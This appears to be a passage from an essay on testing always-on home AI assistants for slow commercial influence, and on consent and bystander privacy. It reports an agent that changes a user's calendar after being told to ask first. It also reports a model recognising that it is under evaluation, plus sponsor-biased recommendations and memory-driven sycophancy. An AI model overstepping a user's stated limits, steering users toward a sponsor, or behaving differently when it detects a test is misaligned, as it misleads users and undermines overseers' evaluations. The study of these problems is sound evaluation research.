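Single-conversation tests can reveal a bias if evaluators combine the results. In *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), ten open-weight models with a mild sponsorship cue in their instructions recommended a sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of cases, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0 percent. Asking for a table is less useful against a display that speaks first, because Ruth would have to interrupt her breakfast to do it.

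Adding up recommendations can still miss bias in the questions asked before them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks about a feature on which the sponsored product does well instead of one that matters more to the user. The part of the system that makes the final recommendation has no information about the sponsor and follows the user's answers faithfully, but the recommendation can still be wrong for the user. If Ruth's display asks whether she wants her coffee tomorrow but never asks what she wants to pay, its suggestion will look reasonable to anyone who reads the conversation.

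Silence is also hard to grade. If the display never mentions a cheaper coffee, there is no reply to assess, so the test has to record each moment when the display could have spoken.

Users also change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two models that help people write email. Both produce a usable draft for 90 percent of routine requests, but the newer model succeeds with 70 percent of difficult requests and the older one with 30 percent. The newer model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages people to bring it difficult requests next. As a result, its success rate over two rounds is 81 percent, compared with 87 percent for the older model. A live comparison by success rate would therefore favour the older model, even though it is no better at either kind of request and a test on fixed prompts would favour the newer one.

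The same could happen in a kitchen. If Ruth trusts a better display with harder problems, its success rate may fall. Testers therefore need to report what people asked each version to do as well as how often it succeeded, and to test both versions in some identical situations.

### Trials, field studies and simulation

Mitchell and colleagues compare the main ways of studying long-term use. Controlled trials can isolate a cause, but people drop out, may behave differently because they know someone is logging them, and usually take part for only a few weeks. Field studies observe natural behaviour but can't establish what caused it. Simulating the user with a language model is fast and exposes nobody to harm, but over long periods the simulated events become unrealistic and the users can turn into stereotypes. Simulation also can't reveal kinds of risk absent from the model's training data.

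Before release there is no ordinary use to study, and a one-year trial is too slow to be the main test. Most testing therefore has to be done in simulation, with a smaller trial to check the simulated results against real people.

Some tests already simulate more than one day. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, in which an agent works for a simulated user over seven to ten simulated days. Events depend on what the agent did earlier, and the user's trust changes with experience. Sometimes the agent should do nothing because the problem has already gone away.

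Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65 out of 100 for the quality of its work. It put urgent work first and deferred the rest in only 52 percent of cases, and every other model did so in less than 20 percent. Claude Opus 5 also matched the user's preference about how far to intervene only 52 percent of the time. These runs had step-by-step reasoning switched off. More reasoning improved the work of one OpenAI model, but its judgement of how far to intervene stopped improving.

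Proactivity-Gym has only ten scenarios, and it measures whether the agent helps and keeps the user's trust. A test of the shopping deal would also have to measure whether the user wants different things by the end of the week, which Proactivity-Gym doesn't do.

### Ninety days in a simulated kitchen

Suppose the maker simulates 200 households for 90 days each. The unit of the test is the trajectory, the whole sequence of contacts between one household and its assistant. The test therefore produces 200 results, however many remarks each household hears.

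Evaluators can often learn more by adding households to a test than by adding days. Li shows in a simplified model that a longer test gives a more precise estimate if the user and the assistant react only weakly to each other. If they react strongly, small early differences keep growing, and the variance of the estimate increases exponentially with the length of the test.

**Sensor records.** The display receives what its sensors would pick up over a day, such as footsteps at seven, a radio advert and an empty coffee tin, instead of typed prompts. *EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-person video of daily life at the scale of a month. *EgoMemReason* (2026) tests models on questions about a week of such video, and a typical question requires them to combine five clips and look back about 26 hours. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) plays video as a continuous stream and scores both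 when an assistant speaks and what it saves to memory.

These benchmarks test memory and timing, not influence, and the people in a recording can't react to the assistant. If the display shows a suggestion to leave early, the person in the video will still leave at ten past eight. The maker could use recordings for the background and have a simulated user respond to the display.

The conversations in the records also need to be spaced realistically over time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that ten references to depressive thoughts may reflect curiosity if they come in one conversation, but may be a warning sign if they are spread over ten weekly conversations. Many language models are poor at judging how much time has passed, and a test that removes the gaps between days could hide this weakness.

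**Memory.** The display has to keep its memory from one day to the next, using the same memory system as the finished product, because a different system can change the results. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then asked a question on the same subject. When GPT-5.2 could read the whole earlier conversation, it switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one on 5.7 percent of moral questions. With three commercial memory systems, the figure was between 18 and 41 percent. On science questions, it stayed below 4 percent with every system.

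This is probably because memory systems store short extracts, which often include the user's claim but omit the assistant's correction. If Ruth says that supermarket coffee is always stale and the display's assistant corrects her, its memory may contain only her claim. A tester who pasted the full conversation into the model would miss most of the problem.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents decide what to save. After a chat in which a user made a claim, the researchers erased the conversation but kept the agent's notes, then asked related questions in a new chat. The answers relied on the claim in 68 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and 36 percent where it hadn't. Agents may have been more likely to save claims they already accepted, so the gap doesn't by itself show how much the notes mattered. But when the researchers firmly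 told one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs without a note. Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Sol failed in about 13 to 15 percent of all runs, depending on the software around it, compared with 53 to 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

To test whether memory makes the display favour the partner, the maker can borrow a method from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers saved a copy of an office assistant's memory after every 200 interactions. They then gave the same 40 requests to the assistant with each saved copy and to an assistant without memory, and stored none of the answers. Because the requests stayed the same, a rise in failures had to come from the memory.

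Without this precaution, an email agent's failure count rose over time with or without memory, because the emails, taken from an employee's mailbox at the energy company Enron, became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. With fixed requests, failures caused by memory still generally increased as the memory grew. Systems that searched widely through old material reached rates of 30 to 50 percent in the two invented offices, while one that favoured recent items mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent. The researchers had chosen requests likely to cause trouble, so these aren't everyday rates. For the shopping deal, the maker could ask the same 40 shopping questions on days 0, 30, 60 and 90 and count how often the partner's name appears on the display.

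The simulated households also need preferences that change over time. *HorizonBench* links these changes to life events and sets their rate using data from real people followed over time. *BeliefShift* (2026) contains 2,400 trajectories of 10 to 50 sessions each, with human labels for the user's beliefs at each session. It distinguishes an assistant that adapts to a real change of mind from one that just goes along with the user.

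Both test how well an assistant keeps up with a changing user. Testing influence also requires the simulated Ruth to respond to the display. She might buy more from the partner after each suggestion, forget some suggestions, and get irritated by the fifth one in a week.

The maker runs the same 90 days again with the display switched on but unable to speak or act. This silent run shows how much households change anyway, for example because a shop cuts its prices. Another run uses the same assistant without the shopping deal, so that the maker can separate the effect of the deal from the effect of having any helpful assistant.

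### Reading the results

The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Silent | Assistant without the deal | Assistant with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping suggestions that name the partner | none | 40% | 55% |
| Share of spending at the partner, day 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of spending at the partner, day 90 | 22% | 24% | 34% |
| Same share, 30 days after removing the assistant | 22% | 23% | 27% |
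| Refused subjects raised again within two weeks | none | 5% | 20% |

The first row measures the direction of the suggestions. With three shopping suggestions a day, the deal adds about 40 mentions of the partner per household over 90 days. A tester could probably detect this from the 270 suggestions made in a single household, but couldn't from one day's three.

The direction means little unless the maker knows what would have been best for the household, because the partner may really have the best coffee. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* includes such cases for its sponsored product. In a simulation, the tester sets the prices and the household's tastes, including tastes the display never asks about, and so can work out which product is best. If the partner has the best product in 40 percent of cases, a figure of 55 percent is hard to defend.

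Spending at the partner rises by 14 points between day 1 and day 90. Of those points, 2 also appear in the silent run, 2 come from having an assistant at all, and the remaining 10 come from the deal. Thirty days after the assistant is removed, 4 of those 10 points remain.

The last row covers whether an assistant still respects a refusal a week later. Earlier tests checked whether an assistant stopped when a user said no, but only within one task. In a scenario from *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, a user tells the agent on the first day to ask before making any change to the calendar, and repeats this on the third day. On the fourth day, the agent adds a review session without asking. The session is useful and causes no clash, so the agent would pass a test that checked only the calendar.

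Thirty people who read week-long logs of this kind reacted more strongly. On a five-point scale, their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting a user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back. They were judging somebody else's assistant, so the changes in trust might be smaller or larger for people who live with one.

### Do simulated users change as people do?

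The spending figures depend on how easily the simulated households change. Those in the table assume that each extra mention of the partner adds 0.7 points to its share of spending and that 3 percent of the accumulated change fades each day. If each mention added only 0.1 points, the same suggestions would shift spending by 1.4 points instead of 10. The simulation can't determine which effect per mention is right, because the tester has to choose it or leave it to the language model that plays the household.

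Language models are poor substitutes for human users in these tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

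A simulated Ruth with these habits would accept too many suggestions and never mute the display in anger. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found a related bias when it compared simulators with real activity logs. The simulated people tended to behave like a cheerful, average person and lost rare and negative behaviour. Such a simulation would leave out unusual people, and slow influence may mostly affect a few of them.

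The evidence on whether models can simulate changes of belief is no more encouraging. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had succeeded, with equal numbers of successes and failures. They were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many, so how easily a simulated household is persuaded could depend on the model used. However, predicting one stranger's reaction to one reply is hard, and a simulator that fails at it could still get the average reaction right.

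Simulated users may also differ from real people on average. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, repeated a study in which people rated a political statement, saw other people's ratings and could revise their own. Simulated versions of 341 participants changed their ratings more than the real people did. With 11 of 12 models, they also followed the group more closely, a statistically reliable difference for eight of those models. The models were fairly small open ones with only basic information about each person, so larger models or more information might give better results. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and took a first step towards closing it by pairing simulators that capture different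 kinds of behaviour.

A simulation is therefore much better evidence about the assistant than about its users. The display did name the partner in 55 percent of its suggestions, even though the users were simulated, but a simulated user's unrealistic reactions can also affect what the display says next. The maker should repeat the test with simulated households that are easy, moderately hard and very hard to influence, and report the full range of results. If the deal shifts spending in the same direction in all of them, the maker can be fairly confident about that direction, even if the size of the effect remains uncertain.

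A panel of real people can narrow the range. If 100 people lived with the display for 30 days and each heard 30 remarks a day, they would provide 90,000 reactions, enough to check how often the simulated households should accept, ignore or refuse a suggestion. The panel would be far too small to measure slow drift. If half of its members had a silent display, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 0.56 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of the open political conversation in the eight-week trial.

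### When the assistant can tell it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in a real home. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

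Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from acting on that knowledge. In 1 to 27 percent of cases in the alignment tests, depending on the kind of test, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. The rates for replayed conversations were much closer to those for real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on all three of the researchers' measures of awareness.

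Ninety simulated days would offer many more clues that it was a test than one conversation would. A household in which nobody mumbles, gets ill or leaves the radio on would look artificial within a week. Real recordings would help, but the simulated shop also has to be convincing. OpenAI had a similar problem with coding agents, which it couldn't run on live systems during a test, so it had a language model imitate the replies of the agent's tools. At first, another model that had to pick the real record chose the imitation only 11.6 percent of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original records, the code and past tool replies, this rose to 49.5 percent, almost the same as guessing.

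A maker of home devices could check for this problem by telling the display in some runs that it is in a test. If the display names the partner less often in those runs, its behaviour depends on whether it detects a test, and the results of the ordinary runs are less trustworthy.

### What it costs and who sets the limit

Computing power need not be the main obstacle. If the display checks whether to speak every 15 seconds for 16 hours a day, 200 households generate about 69 million decisions in 90 days, or 138 million for the two versions that can speak. A small model that takes 11 milliseconds per decision, like the one in the desktop study, would make all 138 million on one processor in less than 18 days. The larger models that write the remarks and simulate the households would add computing time, but they run far less often.

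Human judgement is scarcer, since Pei and colleagues needed 20 annotators for 8,000 responses, and one household hears more remarks than that in a year. People can grade only a sample, so models have to grade the rest. Model judges are lenient about overstepping. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, model judges gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence, although it often went further than the user wanted or not far enough. The maker could use software to count things that don't need judgement, such as mentions of the partner and returns to a refused subject, and save the human graders for things that do.

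Mistakes in the test software can also distort results. When Maier and colleagues reproduced the flight experiment, they found three silent errors in their own setup, each of which had shifted a result by tens of percentage points. A 90-day simulation has many more parts that can fail unnoticed. The maker should build a known bias into one version of the assistant and check that the test detects it.

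Someone also has to decide how much drift is too much. The limit can't be zero, since even the assistant without the deal moved spending by 2 points, perhaps by finding better prices. Li and colleagues argue that an assessment has to name the harmful outcome it tests for, and that both this standard and the evidence should be open to scrutiny. For the shopping deal, a maker could limit how much more a household pays for goods it likes no better, and how often the display brings up a subject again after the household has refused it.

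The maker should set these limits before running the test, but even then it has a reason to set them generously, because it earns money from every extra sale. Outsiders could set them instead, but they would need access to the unreleased assistant to check the result. Users could also set some of the limits. Ruth, for example, might accept a display that moves 10% of her spending to a cheaper shop but object to one that moves 2% of it to a more expensive shop.

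## What does it mean to consent to constant observation?

If Ruth can decide how much of her spending a display may redirect, her agreement must count for something, and it usually does. The display provides a service when it nags her about walking at her request, but the same nagging would be an intrusion from a device she had never agreed to. However, she agreed only once, by tapping a button during set-up, and the display has observed her ever since.

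Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national privacy regulators, explains these conditions in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Medical ethics also requires that people understand the information they are given. An always-on assistant makes all of these conditions harder to meet.

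### Five conditions in one kitchen

Before asking for consent, a company has to tell people who it is, what kinds of data it wants and why, and that they can withdraw consent later. Someone who types an address into a form knows what they are giving the company. The maker of Ruth's display can tell her that it will collect sound, images and movement, but not what they will contain, because nobody knows in March that her sister will be crying at the kitchen table in June.

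Many people don't read what they are agreeing to. Cliff Bentz, a Republican congressman, told a hearing that he often scrolls quickly through privacy policies and clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). A participant quoted in *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) suggested that people consent to household devices by plugging them in, and added, "I don't know whether we know what we're consenting to."

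Shorter policies might help, but people can know about an influence without predicting how it will affect them. Untangled's *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing* reports that in autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and co-authors, telling people in advance that the tool was biased made no difference. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. Ruth could read and believe an accurate warning about her assistant and still misjudge how the assistant affects her.

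Consent is voluntary only if people can refuse without a penalty. The Board gives the example of a lifestyle app that asks to use a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need. If a user agrees but later withdraws, and the app then works only partly, her consent was never valid and the company has to delete the data. By contrast, a shopper who stops sharing her preferences with a fashion retailer and goes back to its general discounts has lost only an incentive that the retailer was allowed to offer.

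Home assistants fall somewhere between these examples. Since 28 March 2025, Alexa owners who choose not to save their recordings have lost personalisation features, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025). Losing a feature is an unavoidable result of refusing if the feature needs saved recordings, but a penalty if it could work without them, and owners have no easy way to tell which applies.

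Consent must also be for a specific purpose. The Board considers "improving users' experience" too vague in most cases, but it is hard to be more specific about an assistant that might help with anything. The maker could ask separately about traffic, sleep, shopping and so on, but with four devices and ten purposes, Ruth would have 40 choices to make.

Finally, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Ruth agreed through the display, she must be able to withdraw there too, without having to call customer service. The company must then stop collecting and using her data, and delete what it holds unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Neither step reverses the effect the sleep reports have already had on Ruth, who may still think of herself as a bad sleeper after the company deletes them.

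### Observation, inference and influence

Suppose the display's microphone picks up sound in Ruth's kitchen. From her voice and the hours she keeps, the software infers that she is lonely in the evenings, and the assistant uses this to decide when to suggest a takeaway. She could reasonably agree to the listening but object to the inference and its use. She might also accept the inference if it led the assistant to suggest calling her sister, but not if it was used to bring business to a restaurant.

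People may mind what an assistant infers about them more than the observation behind it. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cautions that users may be uncomfortable with an assistant that seems to infer too much too soon, and recommends that it adapt gradually and let them correct it. The reporter who wore the Bee wristband had agreed to let it record her, but her consent didn't make its claim about her anxiety more accurate or welcome.

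*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes stricter consent requirements for more intimate signals. This rule works for a heart-rate sensor, but many signals become intimate only when combined with others. The time Ruth turns off the kitchen light reveals little until the software compares it with her voice, her calendar and data from last winter.

European regulators treat consent to one use of data as separate from consent to another. In an example from the European Data Protection Board, subscribers agree to let a cable network suggest films based on what they watch. If the network later wants to let other companies target adverts using the same viewing habits, it has to ask again, even though it would collect no new data. A display that moved from traffic warnings to sponsored suggestions would be in a similar position.

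These rules concern personal data, but an assistant can influence people without using any. A display that recommended a sponsor's coffee to every household would steer Ruth without using any information about her. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added little to political persuasion, so rules about data could leave much of an assistant's influence unregulated.

Consent to influence would have to cover the goal, the method and who benefits. Ruth can assess "We will try to get you to walk more, by reminding you in the evening and comparing you with your sister, and nobody pays us for this", but not "Suggestions tailored to you". The method matters because she might welcome reminders but object to manipulation, even if it got her to walk more.

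### Saying yes again after a year

Suppose the display asks Ruth after a year whether she wants to continue, and she says yes. Her answer is reassuring only if the assistant hasn't altered her judgement. It may have made her easier to please, as Carroll and colleagues warn, and then she will renew whether or not that change was acceptable.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the year's changes were acceptable by some fair standard. Suppose also that, if the changes did not affect her judgement, Ruth would renew in 90 percent of the acceptable cases and 20 percent of the unacceptable ones. Her "yes" would then raise the chance that they were acceptable to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent. If unacceptable changes tend to make her content, so that she renews in 80 percent of those cases, her "yes" would raise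 it only to 53 percent. A "no" would still be informative, since it would lower the chance to 33 percent.

People often endorse changes that friends, teachers and therapists have made in them. Someone who leaves therapy less afraid of crowds is usually glad, and we don't dismiss that gladness because the therapy caused it. So Ruth's consent isn't invalid just because an assistant shaped her preferences.

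In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that whether consent is fully effective depends on how the preference behind it was formed. One of his examples is a patient who chooses risky surgery because everyone around them has always taught that only a productive life has value. The preference is genuine, but the consent is less than fully effective because the patient had little access to other ways of thinking. In another example, Holt never wanted children but has one under heavy social pressure. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees things, and play that once seemed dull becomes part of their bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, because close attention to being a parent changed the preference and left Holt free to decide.

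Pettigrew writes about unjust social pressure, which a kitchen display doesn't exert, but the distinction is still useful. If the assistant suggests piano lessons and Ruth comes to hear more in the music, her renewal resembles Holt's consent. If it starts mentioning only what its maker sells, she is more like the patient. Sixty evenings of video are harder to classify. Ruth paid attention to the videos and may have found real merit in them, but the assistant chose what she attended to and gave her fewer chances to find merit in walking.

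A patient's approval of therapy is also better evidence than a user's approval of an always-on assistant, because the patient knows what the therapy is for, spends most of the week away from the therapist, and has a professional body to complain to. Financial interest isn't the difference, since a therapist earns money from further sessions.

The philosopher Eric Chwang defends consent given after the fact. He answers the objection that hindsight distorts people's judgement by arguing that judgement can be distorted beforehand too. That is fair, since Ruth could also have misjudged the display on the day she bought it. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest when the company asking for her approval also runs the system that may have distorted her judgement.

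Two other replies rely less on how Ruth feels at the end of the year, and both change the form of her consent. She could name her goals in advance, or someone else could review what the assistant did.

### Alternatives to a single agreement

**Consent could expire.** The company could stop observing after six months unless Ruth agrees again. She could then end the arrangement by doing nothing, but the renewal problem would remain. Existing controls mostly limit how long data is kept instead. Amazon lets customers have recordings deleted automatically after three or 18 months, or not saved at all, while the assistant keeps running.

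Few people may use such controls if they have to find them. Until March 2025, Amazon offered a setting that kept voice recordings from leaving the device, and said that less than 0.03 percent of customers used it, according to SecurityWeek. The setting protected almost nobody, but that doesn't show that people didn't care, because it worked on only three models, and only in the United States in English. An expiry date that applies by default would protect people without their having to find a setting.

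**Consent by context.** The assistant could ask for data only when it becomes relevant, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes for records of web browsing. Ruth would understand a question about her calendar better when she is planning a trip than during set-up. But three questions a day come to about 1,100 a year, and the Board warns of "click fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* suggests reducing the burden by asking people to reflect only on decisions that may have serious consequences, but the assistant would then have to judge which decisions those are. Asking aloud also brings back the risk that the assistant takes a "yes" meant for Ruth's sister as permission.

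Another option is to treat putting on the device as consent. *The Pen* (2026) describes an ear-worn assistant that people use for one short task and then take off. Each session has a clear purpose and an obvious end, so the user needs no extra prompts. However, the assistant can't help when it would have needed to notice something before the user put it on, and *The Pen* still reports tensions between users' control and their social comfort.

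Ruth could tell the assistant in January that she wants to walk more and spend less. This might take her half an hour, plus occasional updates, and would provide a standard that the assistant hadn't yet influenced. If she later changed her mind, the assistant would have to choose between holding her to her original values and following her current ones. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) calls this choice the Anchoring Problem.

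Lang proposes that the assistant reason with the user about the gap. It would keep one model of who Ruth is and another of who she wants to be, revise both, and question sudden changes of course. After a month of videos, it might ask whether she has given up on walking or is just tired. This is better than silently picking either version of Ruth. But the assistant that caused the drift would be leading this conversation and could steer it too. Lang acknowledges that people's picture of who they want to be may be incomplete or contradictory.

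Lang makes an argument but doesn't test it in a trial, so it doesn't show how many people would set useful goals. Users also can't assume that an assistant will respect their goals. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, for example, an assistant changed a calendar without approval.

**A trial period without the device.** Ruth could put the display in a cupboard before deciding whether to renew. If its influence faded as fast as the changes in political opinion did in the British experiments, about 6 percent would remain after 90 days, though habits may last longer. This option is the hardest for the user, who loses the useful reminders along with the doubtful suggestions. Someone who needs medical prompts would have to keep those. Researchers have withdrawn devices and apps in experiments, but that doesn't show whether ordinary owners would take a long break voluntarily. A company could make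 the break easier by pausing one feature at a time.

Ruth could make her sister a delegate who sees summaries of what the assistant has suggested and can stop a feature that looks suspicious. This would take little effort from Ruth, but her sister would have to read the summaries, and Ruth would lose some privacy. Her sister may also object to changes that Ruth has good reason to like, so it seems sensible to let her pause a feature but not approve one on Ruth's behalf.

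People who read logs for *Foundations of Proactive Agents* reacted when an agent ignored its user's wishes, which is some evidence that outsiders can notice a problem. But a broken rule is easier to spot than a slow drift, and none of these readers had to read logs every month for years. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) suggests assemblies in which people decide together how companies may use data. This would spread the work and give users more bargaining power, but an assembly could hardly judge whether Ruth's taste for video was a discovery or a loss.

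The most direct way to address the renewal problem would be for Ruth to set goals beforehand and take a break from the assistant before deciding whether to renew. She would then have an earlier standard to judge it by and some distance from it.

### What the law requires in Europe and America

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. If Ruth has asked for traffic warnings, the company may be able to use her calendar without separate consent because it needs the calendar to provide them. Health data are more strictly protected. A contract isn't a sufficient ground for using them, so the company needs explicit consent unless another exception applies. A kitchen microphone makes this boundary hard to maintain because it also picks up conversations about health.

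Even with consent, a company may not collect data it doesn't need for its stated purpose, or treat people unfairly. It has to prove that it obtained valid consent, and it can't quietly switch to another legal ground after someone withdraws.

The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent. The Board recommends refreshing consent at suitable intervals, and considers the original consent invalid once the use of data changes considerably. It also says that inappropriate pressure or influence invalidates consent if it prevents people from exercising their free will. This might apply to an assistant that spent a year making Ruth attached to it before asking her to renew her consent, although the Board's examples mostly involve withheld services and unequal power.

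Parts of these rules may soon change. The European Commission has proposed letting people answer cookie requests with one click and save their choices centrally in a browser, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. That would reduce click fatigue on websites but do little for users of smart speakers. Member states agreed their position on the wider reform in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with Parliament.

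The United States has no general federal privacy law, though 22 states have their own. A Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, would let companies use most data until a person opts out, and require advance consent only for sensitive data. In Europe, when a company relies on consent, silence doesn't count as consent. The bill would also limit companies to collecting what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. Roll Call reports that Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that a company could then justify almost any collection by disclosing it in a policy few people read.

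The bill would override state laws, including Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data. That ban protects people even if they consented to the sale, which is useful when a device's owner can't foresee what it will record. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) reports that experts didn't expect Congress to pass a privacy law that year.

### When the user can't freely agree

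Suppose Ruth's father has dementia. Soon after his diagnosis he agreed to a camera and a speaker that reminds him to take his tablets. Two years later he has forgotten agreeing and hangs a towel over the camera. Lang notes that we let people revise advance directives (instructions for their future care) because we accept that values change. But the father may have the same values as before and just no longer know what the camera is for.

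Someone who can no longer give valid consent can still refuse, and the towel should be given weight as a refusal even if he can't explain it. His family might have good reason to override it for the tablets, but hardly for shopping suggestions. He also can't make much use of a right to withdraw if he doesn't remember that the device is there, so someone else has to keep checking whether it still helps him.

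With children, there may be no settled earlier preferences to compare with later ones. A girl who has grown up with an assistant may endorse it at 16 partly because it helped form her tastes. Her parents' agreement doesn't solve this, since they may also benefit when it keeps her entertained. For online services offered directly to children, the GDPR lets them consent for themselves from 16, or as young as 13 if a country chooses.

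Some European authorities want to go further. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 to use AI companions without parental consent, according to TechGDPR's *Digital omnibus*. German regulators proposed that children shouldn't be able to consent to profiling or advertising at all, which would remove the need to judge what a child understands. American lawmakers have relied more on parents. A House subcommittee advanced a bill on parental consent for social media in September, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

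Employees may fully understand a device and still be unable to refuse it. The Board considers their consent unlikely to be free, because they may fear the consequences of saying no. It allows exceptions, such as a film crew recording in an office where anyone who objects gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. A warehouse that hands out smart glasses would need to offer an equally good job without them. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the proposed GDPR reform would weaken workers' data rights. An employer may also choose what a device encourages workers to do, for example by having a watch encourage nurses to take shorter breaks.

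Insurers can charge customers more for refusing to be observed. In the Board's example of a bank, customers don't freely consent to marketing if refusing would raise their fees, but the GDPR doesn't forbid every incentive. Suppose an insurer charges €100 a month, or €80 for customers who wear its watch. It could call the €20 difference a reward for wearing the watch, but if it used to charge everyone €80, the difference is a penalty for refusing. A customer who can't spare the extra €240 a year is much less free to refuse than one who can.

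## What is owed to people who never chose the device?

A bystander is anyone a device observes who did not choose to use it. For example, a customer who wears her insurer's watch gets a discount, but the people who talk near her are observed without being asked and get nothing in return. Alignment concerns the people an assistant acts for, so an assistant can serve its wearer perfectly and still wrong bystanders.

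### From the café to the back seat

Strangers have the least chance to protect themselves. A watch looks the same whether or not it is listening, so they may not know there is anything to refuse. No wearer can ask everyone in a café for consent, so the main thing owed to strangers is that the device keeps nothing about them.

A wearer can ask friends and colleagues for permission to record, but asking is awkward. Eadicicco asked before recording and found it so strange at social gatherings that her three devices often stayed in a backpack or a drawer. All three have recording lights, but people rarely look at someone's wrist or shirt while talking. Refusing is awkward too, especially for a junior colleague whose manager wears the recorder. Friends and colleagues should therefore be asked before the recording starts. An earlier recorder, Limitless, had a "consent mode" for new voices, but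 it was reportedly off by default, according to Santa Clara University's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*.

People who live with the owner usually know about the device but can't avoid it without leaving the room. Apple doesn't offer Siri Recap to anyone under 18, but that doesn't stop a parent's watch from summarising what a child says. Others in the household are also exposed to the assistant's influence. If Ruth's display keeps suggesting one shop, everyone at breakfast hears the suggestions, although only Ruth agreed to them.

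Passengers can't walk away from a moving car, and the driver controls the settings. But a car holds few people, so the driver can easily tell everyone about the assistant and offer to switch it off. A taxi passenger may not know the car has an assistant, and so may not ask about it.

### What the watch picked up

Apple describes several protections for people near a Siri Recap wearer. The summaries don't label speakers, though names spoken aloud may appear. The software favours the conversation most audible to the wearer, pauses while the wearer listens to something through paired headphones, and is designed to leave out financial data and identity numbers. Live Rewind, which shows the last 15 seconds of speech, plays a chime and fills the watch's screen with an animation. Apple asks wearers to consider whether conversations around them might be private.

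Cox tested these protections by wearing the watch over Thanksgiving weekend and then to a café. It summarised his chat with a barista, including how the barista had got a video game cheaply. While Cox sat typing in a corner, it also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, with details such as the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox hadn't consciously heard some of these details. At home, the watch captured his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room.

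Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) reports Cox's finding that Siri Recap gives no signal to people nearby, and that the Live Rewind chime was sometimes inaudible. When Cox asked about the conversations he had taken no part in, Apple repeated that the feature is designed to summarise whatever is most audible to the wearer, which in a quiet café may well be a stranger.

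*New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) also describes a test by Victoria Song of The Verge, whose watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were about her. Song attributes such mistakes to Apple's decision not to train the feature on the wearer's voice, which makes it harder for the software to detect when she is in a conversation. An assistant that stored those summaries could later give her advice based on events in a stranger's life, such as a divorce.

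Leaving out speakers' identities also makes a summary less useful. A summary that says someone promised to book the hall is little help to a wearer who has forgotten who it was. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), based on two weeks of use, concluded that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness.

Removing names protects people least at home, where they say the most private things. An unlabelled remark about being in therapy could have come from anyone in a crowded café, but in a flat shared by two people, the wearer knows who said it.

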